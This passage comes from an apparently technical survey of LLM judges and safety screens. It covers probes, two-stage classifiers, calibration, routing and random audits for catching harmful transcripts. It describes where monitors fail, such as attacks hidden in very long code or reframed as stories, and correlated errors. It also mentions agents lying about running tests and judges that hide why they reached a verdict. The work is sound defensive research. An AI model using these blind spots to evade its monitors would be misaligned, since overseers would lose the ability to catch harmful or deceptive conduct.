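The lead of 3.35 points is about 41 more passes in 1,228 tests. If the two sets of results were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 points. The true margin is probably smaller because both policies were tested on the same problems, but Han and colleagues report no confidence interval. The lead over using the test result alone is better supported, because it was 2.0 to 2.6 points across three model families. The comparison with the prompted judge covers only one policy and code tasks.

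### Explanations written after the verdict

When a judge gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't have caused the verdict. It might still describe the judge's real reasons, or it might defend a verdict the judge reached another way.

Mahmud reports 15 answers in which a model gave its verdict, then worked through the code and reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained that it computed the wrong logical function. When Mahmud changed the output format to put the reason before the verdict, the models got all 15 right.

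Mahmud then varied the order and the instructions separately, using three models that the new format had helped. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the code step by step but still give the verdict first lowered accuracy by 1 point and tripled the output length. Reasoning that came after the verdict rarely changed it.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for reasons for a verdict that the judge's explanation leaves out. Judges compared pairs of summaries, and only the labels on the summaries changed. Some labels gave the true source, some gave the wrong one, and some were impressive but meaningless badges. The explanations shifted towards whatever the labels suggested. Making the judges write down evidence from the text before scoring reduced this effect. *The Silent Judge* similarly found that judges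 favoured answers labelled as new but never mentioned the label.

Asking a model for its reasons later may not reveal them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into models' private reasoning that led them to omit an expected item from a list. When asked why the item was missing, the models tended not to acknowledge the hint.

In Mahmud's audit, however, 94% of the explanations for caught bugs identified the real defect, so those defects probably had something to do with the verdicts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint that influenced the answer, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Such omissions are also hard to measure. When that paper used gpt-oss-20b to decide whether a model had admitted relying on a hint, only 36% of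 the admissions it reported were real according to human labels.

Researchers can also test what causes a verdict by editing the judge's internal activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) did this with 41 judges and found that the edits first changed the verdict at a median depth of 58% through the layers. This is better evidence of the cause than the judge's own account, but it only identifies a place in the network and doesn't give a reason that a person could check.

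For a critique, the cause of the verdict often matters less than whether the claim is true. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a witness, meaning evidence that lets someone else check the claim, such as a counterexample or a failing test. For the averaging program, the list [4, −2, 6] is a sufficient witness no matter how the judge came to suspect the last line. Anyone can run the program on that list and see that it returns 3.33 instead of 5.

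## Screening behaviour and passing doubtful cases to a slower judge

A screen checks everything a deployed model does, whereas a critic usually checks an answer that someone already wants checked. The screen is used to find the few transcripts with problems, such as a user getting help with a cyberattack or an agent lying about having run its tests. Nearly all the transcripts are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms.

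### Rare cases and false alarms

Say that 100 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, and that a fast screen catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 bad transcripts and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. If π is the share of transcripts that are bad, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

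In a test set where half the cases are bad, like Mahmud's chip designs, 99% of the same screen's flags would be right, so the problem would not show up. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 1,089 flags would need 91 hours.

A slower judge can read the flagged transcripts first. If it catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, 81 bad transcripts and about 20 harmless ones stay flagged, so about four out of five remaining flags are correct. The judge reads only 1,089 transcripts. If it read all 100,000 without the screen, it would find 90 bad ones but also flag 1,998 harmless ones.

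This calculation assumes that the screen and the judge make independent errors. The judge's 2% error rate is an average over all harmless transcripts, but it now receives only those the screen flagged. Both might wrongly flag a nurse's question about lethal doses, for example. The table keeps each one's overall error rates the same and changes only how much their errors overlap.

| Overlap | Bad transcripts found | Harmless transcripts still flagged | Flags that are right |
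|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| Judge repeats a quarter of the screen's false alarms | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Judge repeats all the screen's errors | 90 | 999 | 8% |

In the last row, the slower judge adds nothing. It finds 90 bad transcripts instead of 81 only because the ten it would miss are the same ten the screen has already let through. Running the judge on the transcripts the screen let through would catch none of those ten.

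### Probes

The cheapest screens are probes. To train one, a developer collects labelled prompts, runs them through the language model and saves its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at a particular layer. The developer then fits a small classifier to predict the labels from these numbers and leaves the language model itself unchanged. A simple linear probe calculates

score = (1/n) · Σ w · xⱼ + b

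where xⱼ is the list of activations at token j, n is the number of tokens, and the weights w and the constant b come from training. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, and the developer chooses a cutoff.

The probe adds very little work because the model already computes the activations to answer the user. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, count about 377,000 operations per token for a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A separate judge with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The saving requires access to the model's activations, which customers who use the model over the internet usually don't have.

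McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The tests used quite different material, including clinical notes and conversations about mental health, and the probes still had an average AUC above 0.91. They use around a million times less compute than a large language-model judge.

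An AUC of 0.91 overstates how useful the probe is as a screen. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model judge. In the example above, that probe would flag 43 bad transcripts and 999 harmless ones. Much of the AUC comes from cutoffs that would flag a fifth or a half of all traffic, which is too much when screening for rare cases unless the next stage also takes little compute.

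GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes, though people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels. McKenzie and colleagues also found that single words could mislead their probe, even though they had tried to filter out training examples whose labels could be guessed from one word. The probe flagged a harmless message from someone who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". Training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it significantly.

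### When the prompts get longer

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data contained short prompts and multi-turn conversations. In some tests, they hid a request in computer code, using long prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe that averages over tokens is almost certain to fail here. If 50 tokens of a harmful request each score +10 and the other 899,950 tokens each score −1, the average is about −1, the same as for harmless code. One remedy is to take a moving average along the text and use its highest value, which picks out the request. But a long text also has many more harmless passages that could score high by chance. The table shows both problems and includes results for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge.

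| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests learns how much weight to give each token, computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. It handled long prompts well without training on any, and used less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as the language-model judge. Training a simpler probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute as training on short prompts.

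Other unfamiliar data remained difficult. The selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The probe also flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known breach had happened, though Flash flagged 14.1% of those.

Base rates also influenced the choice of cutoff. Kramár and colleagues picked the cutoff that minimised a weighted average of the error rates, with false alarms on ordinary traffic given ten times the weight of missed attacks. Weighting misses more heavily would lower the cutoff and might also favour a different probe.

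### Two stages in practice

The cost of a two-stage screen is

total cost = first-stage cost + f · second-stage cost

where f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. (Bad cases are too rare to affect the cost much.) Suppose the second stage costs as much to run as the model it protects, and f is 5%. With a probe that costs 0.1% as much, the total is 5.1%. With a small language model that costs 2%, it is 7%.

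Those illustrative figures come from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study of requests about biological weapons. On its own, their best low-compute probe performed about as well as a separate classifier using 2% to 9% as much compute as the protected model. Using the probe as a first stage before a full-size classifier cut compute by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance. At some settings, the two stages together did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest the same explanation as in the transcript example. If the two stages make different enough errors, the first removes many harmless cases that the second would have wrongly flagged, and few of the harmful ones.

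Anthropic later ran such a system on real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score each exchange as the model wrote its reply. The training labels describe whole exchanges, and an exchange labelled harmful may begin with several harmless paragraphs. To avoid training the probe to flag those paragraphs, their method gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. It also averages scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd token from triggering a flag.

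When the probe's score passed a cutoff, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 read the exchange, and the final score combined the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe. During a month-long trial that recorded verdicts without acting on them, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. False alarms therefore can't have exceeded 0.05% of traffic, but the trial gives no count of the harmful exchanges that the system missed.

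Separate tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information give some idea of how often the probe misses them. With a cutoff that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe alone missed about 1.4% of the attempts. The combined system used 3.5% as much computing as Anthropic's previous one. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the original system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and the new one adds about 1%.

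Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that, on the recorded attempts, the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with those of a second, smaller classifier. Combining the Haiku classifier with the probe stopped more attempts than combining it with the smaller classifier. This is good evidence that a probe and a text classifier miss different attempts. It is weaker evidence about shared false alarms, which made most of the difference in the transcript example, because all the recorded exchanges were attempts to obtain harmful information.

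### Calibration and ranking

Anthropic's first stage passes on whatever looks suspicious. Another approach is to pass on whatever the first judge is unsure about, and that depends on what its confidence means. A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right. In this made-up example, both judges are right on 800 of 1,000 cases:

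| Judge | Confidence | Verdicts | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 500 | 475 (95%) |
| A | 0.90 | 500 | 325 (65%) |
| B | 0.80 | 1,000 | 800 (80%) |

Judge B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to check. Judge A is overconfident, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.145. But if a developer can recheck 500 cases, the ones where A gave a confidence of 0.90 contain 175 of its 200 errors, while 500 of B's cases would contain about 100 errors.

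For routing, the judge mainly needs to rank its verdicts from doubtful to safe. A developer with labelled cases can fix A's calibration by reading 0.99 as 0.95 and 0.90 as 0.65, which leaves the ranking unchanged. No such adjustment can fix B. But without labelled cases, calibration matters a great deal, because the developer has to take the confidence at face value. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), cutoffs chosen that way did not reliably deliver the level of human agreement the user asked for. A learned measure of confidence, with a cutoff fitted on 500 labelled cases, reached that level more often.

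According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, a model trained directly on the right labels with a suitable penalty tends to become calibrated, but a judge made by prompting a general-purpose model gets no such training, so taking its confidence at face value is risky. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes such judges as systematically overconfident and uses linear probes to estimate their uncertainty instead. Calibration also depends on how the developer obtains the confidence. In one set of comparisons by Landesberg, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.27 when the confidence came from token probabilities and 0.12 when the judge had to state the probability that one answer was better.

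### Sending doubtful cases onward

Lee and colleagues set a single cutoff on their safety judge's confidence, while Kramár and colleagues set two on their probe's score. Their system accepts prompts that score below the lower cutoff, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the error was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped.

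Choosing the doubtful cases is harder when bad cases are rare. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the probe's median score to a larger model, because they didn't trust the probe's calibration enough to use a score of 0.5 instead. This worked on their test sets, where half of the cases were high-stakes and the median fell near the boundary between high and low stakes. In traffic where one transcript in a thousand is bad, the median transcript is plainly harmless and the doubtful ones have scores close to the top of the range.

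Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested sending a fast judge's low-confidence verdicts on pairs of answers to a slower judge. The fast judge was JEV, a commercial service that returns a choice and its probabilities without any text, at about 4 cents per thousand verdicts. The slower judge was GPT-6, at about $12 per thousand. JEV judged every pair in both orders, and pairs on which its confidence fell below a cutoff went to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, 31% went to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

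The saving depends heavily on the material. On RewardBench, which contains many ordinary chat questions, 25% of pairs went to GPT-6. On JudgeBench, where many verdicts require working through maths, code or logic, 65% did. In a final test on two new collections of questions with checkable answers, 74% of pairs went to GPT-6, and the combination exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the cost.

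Li and colleagues needed only about 100 labelled pairs to set a cutoff, if they chose it cautiously. Picking the cutoff that looked best on those pairs carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. The risk fell to about 5% when they also required a pessimistic estimate to be acceptable.

Low confidence can have two causes, and a slower judge helps with only one of them. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, separate them in a reward model that compares two answers. The model computes

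p = g / u

where g is how strongly it prefers the first answer and u is at least 1 and grows as the pair becomes less like the training data. The sigmoid of p is the probability that people prefer the first answer. If g = 0.5 and u = 1, then p = 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. If g = 2 and u = 4, p and the probability are exactly the same. The first pair is familiar, and people are simply divided about such answers, so a stronger judge has little to add. The second is unfamiliar, and a stronger judge might well know better. Xu and colleagues therefore send pairs to a reasoning judge when u is high, whatever the value of p.

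The reward model's accuracy did fall as u rose. Sending the high-u pairs to the reasoning judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number at random, and it also produced better policies. It fits easily into reinforcement learning, because the advantage of an answer can be written as its average lead over the other answers in a group of K:

advantage of answer i = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ (r_i − r_j)

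The difference between two answers can come from either judge. A group of four answers has six pairs, and if the reward model's verdicts on two of them are uncertain, only those two pairs have to go to the slower judge.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues use a router to decide whether the judge should reason, based on a numerical summary of the question and both answers rather than on the judge's confidence. They ran the judge with and without reasoning on thousands of labelled pairs and recorded which verdicts were right and how many tokens each took. They then trained the router on these records to get as many verdicts right as possible while keeping average token use within a limit.

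A router can go wrong when the questions change. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight in training to pairs that the router handled badly:

weight ∝ exp((average reward − reward on this pair)/τ)

The reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so with τ = 1 a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. The method similarly gives more weight to pairs that take many tokens to judge. In one test, reasoning took 3.4 times as many tokens as a fast verdict on the training questions but 4.7 times as many on the new ones. The version that guarded only against higher token use stayed within its token budget but lost some accuracy. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the full method was 1.1 points more accurate than the best of three other routers, and both used 3.4 times as many tokens as fast judging.

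### Confident errors and random audits

Routing by confidence can't correct the fast judge's confident errors, because it never sends those cases to the slower judge. JEV's confidence was 0.9 or more in 12% to 21% of its errors on pairs, depending on the collection. GPT-6 did worse by this measure, at 25% to 41%.

Confidence is also least informative where surface features mislead the judge. Li and colleagues measured how often a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one (the AUC for detecting errors). The AUC was 0.84 when the two answers were written in the same style and 0.76 when the wrong one was more elaborate. On ordinary prose with no reference text, every language-model judge they tested was confident but close to chance, so a system that accepted confident verdicts would mostly accept guesses.

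A router trained on whether verdicts were right, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, can in principle send a confident verdict to a slower judge if the fast judge was often wrong on similar pairs in training. It needs labels for those pairs to do this. A system that sends people only its flagged or doubtful cases gets no labels for the cases it confidently clears, so its developer learns how many flags were wrong but not which cases it missed. Having people check a random sample of the cleared cases would provide those labels.

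For common errors, a small audit is enough. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 94.7% of the time, so checking 200 of those verdicts should turn up about 11 errors. If the true accuracy is near 50%, as with the prose, even 50 checks would show it. The audit should compare verdicts with human judgements or known answers. GPT-6 was right on 94.4% of the pairs where JEV was confident, so it is no more accurate than JEV there. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison in which three other inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, and so would have missed them in an audit.

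Rare errors are much harder to find. The screen in the first example let through 98,911 transcripts, 10 of them bad. A random audit of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including even one. If all 1,000 are harmless, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad ones is about 3 in 1,000, or nearly 300 missed transcripts, so the screen might be catching fewer than a quarter of the bad ones. To bring that limit down to 10 transcripts, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 and find no bad ones.

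Auditing more heavily just below the cutoff saves some work if most misses are near misses. An auditor could read 10% of the 5,000 highest-scoring transcripts that passed and about 0.5% of the rest, then estimate the total by counting each bad transcript as 10 if it came from the first group and about 190 if it came from the second. The estimate stays very rough for confident errors, because each one the auditor finds adds about 190 to it.

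Another option is to plant bad transcripts in the traffic and count how many get through. If the screen misses 20 out of 200, its miss rate is about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 15%. Planted cases can be easier to spot than real ones, as Mahmud found with bugs, so the real miss rate may be higher. They also test only for kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant, so the random audit is the only check on the rest. If the audit finds several confident errors of one kind, the developer can send every case of that kind to a slower judge or a person, however confident the fast judge is.
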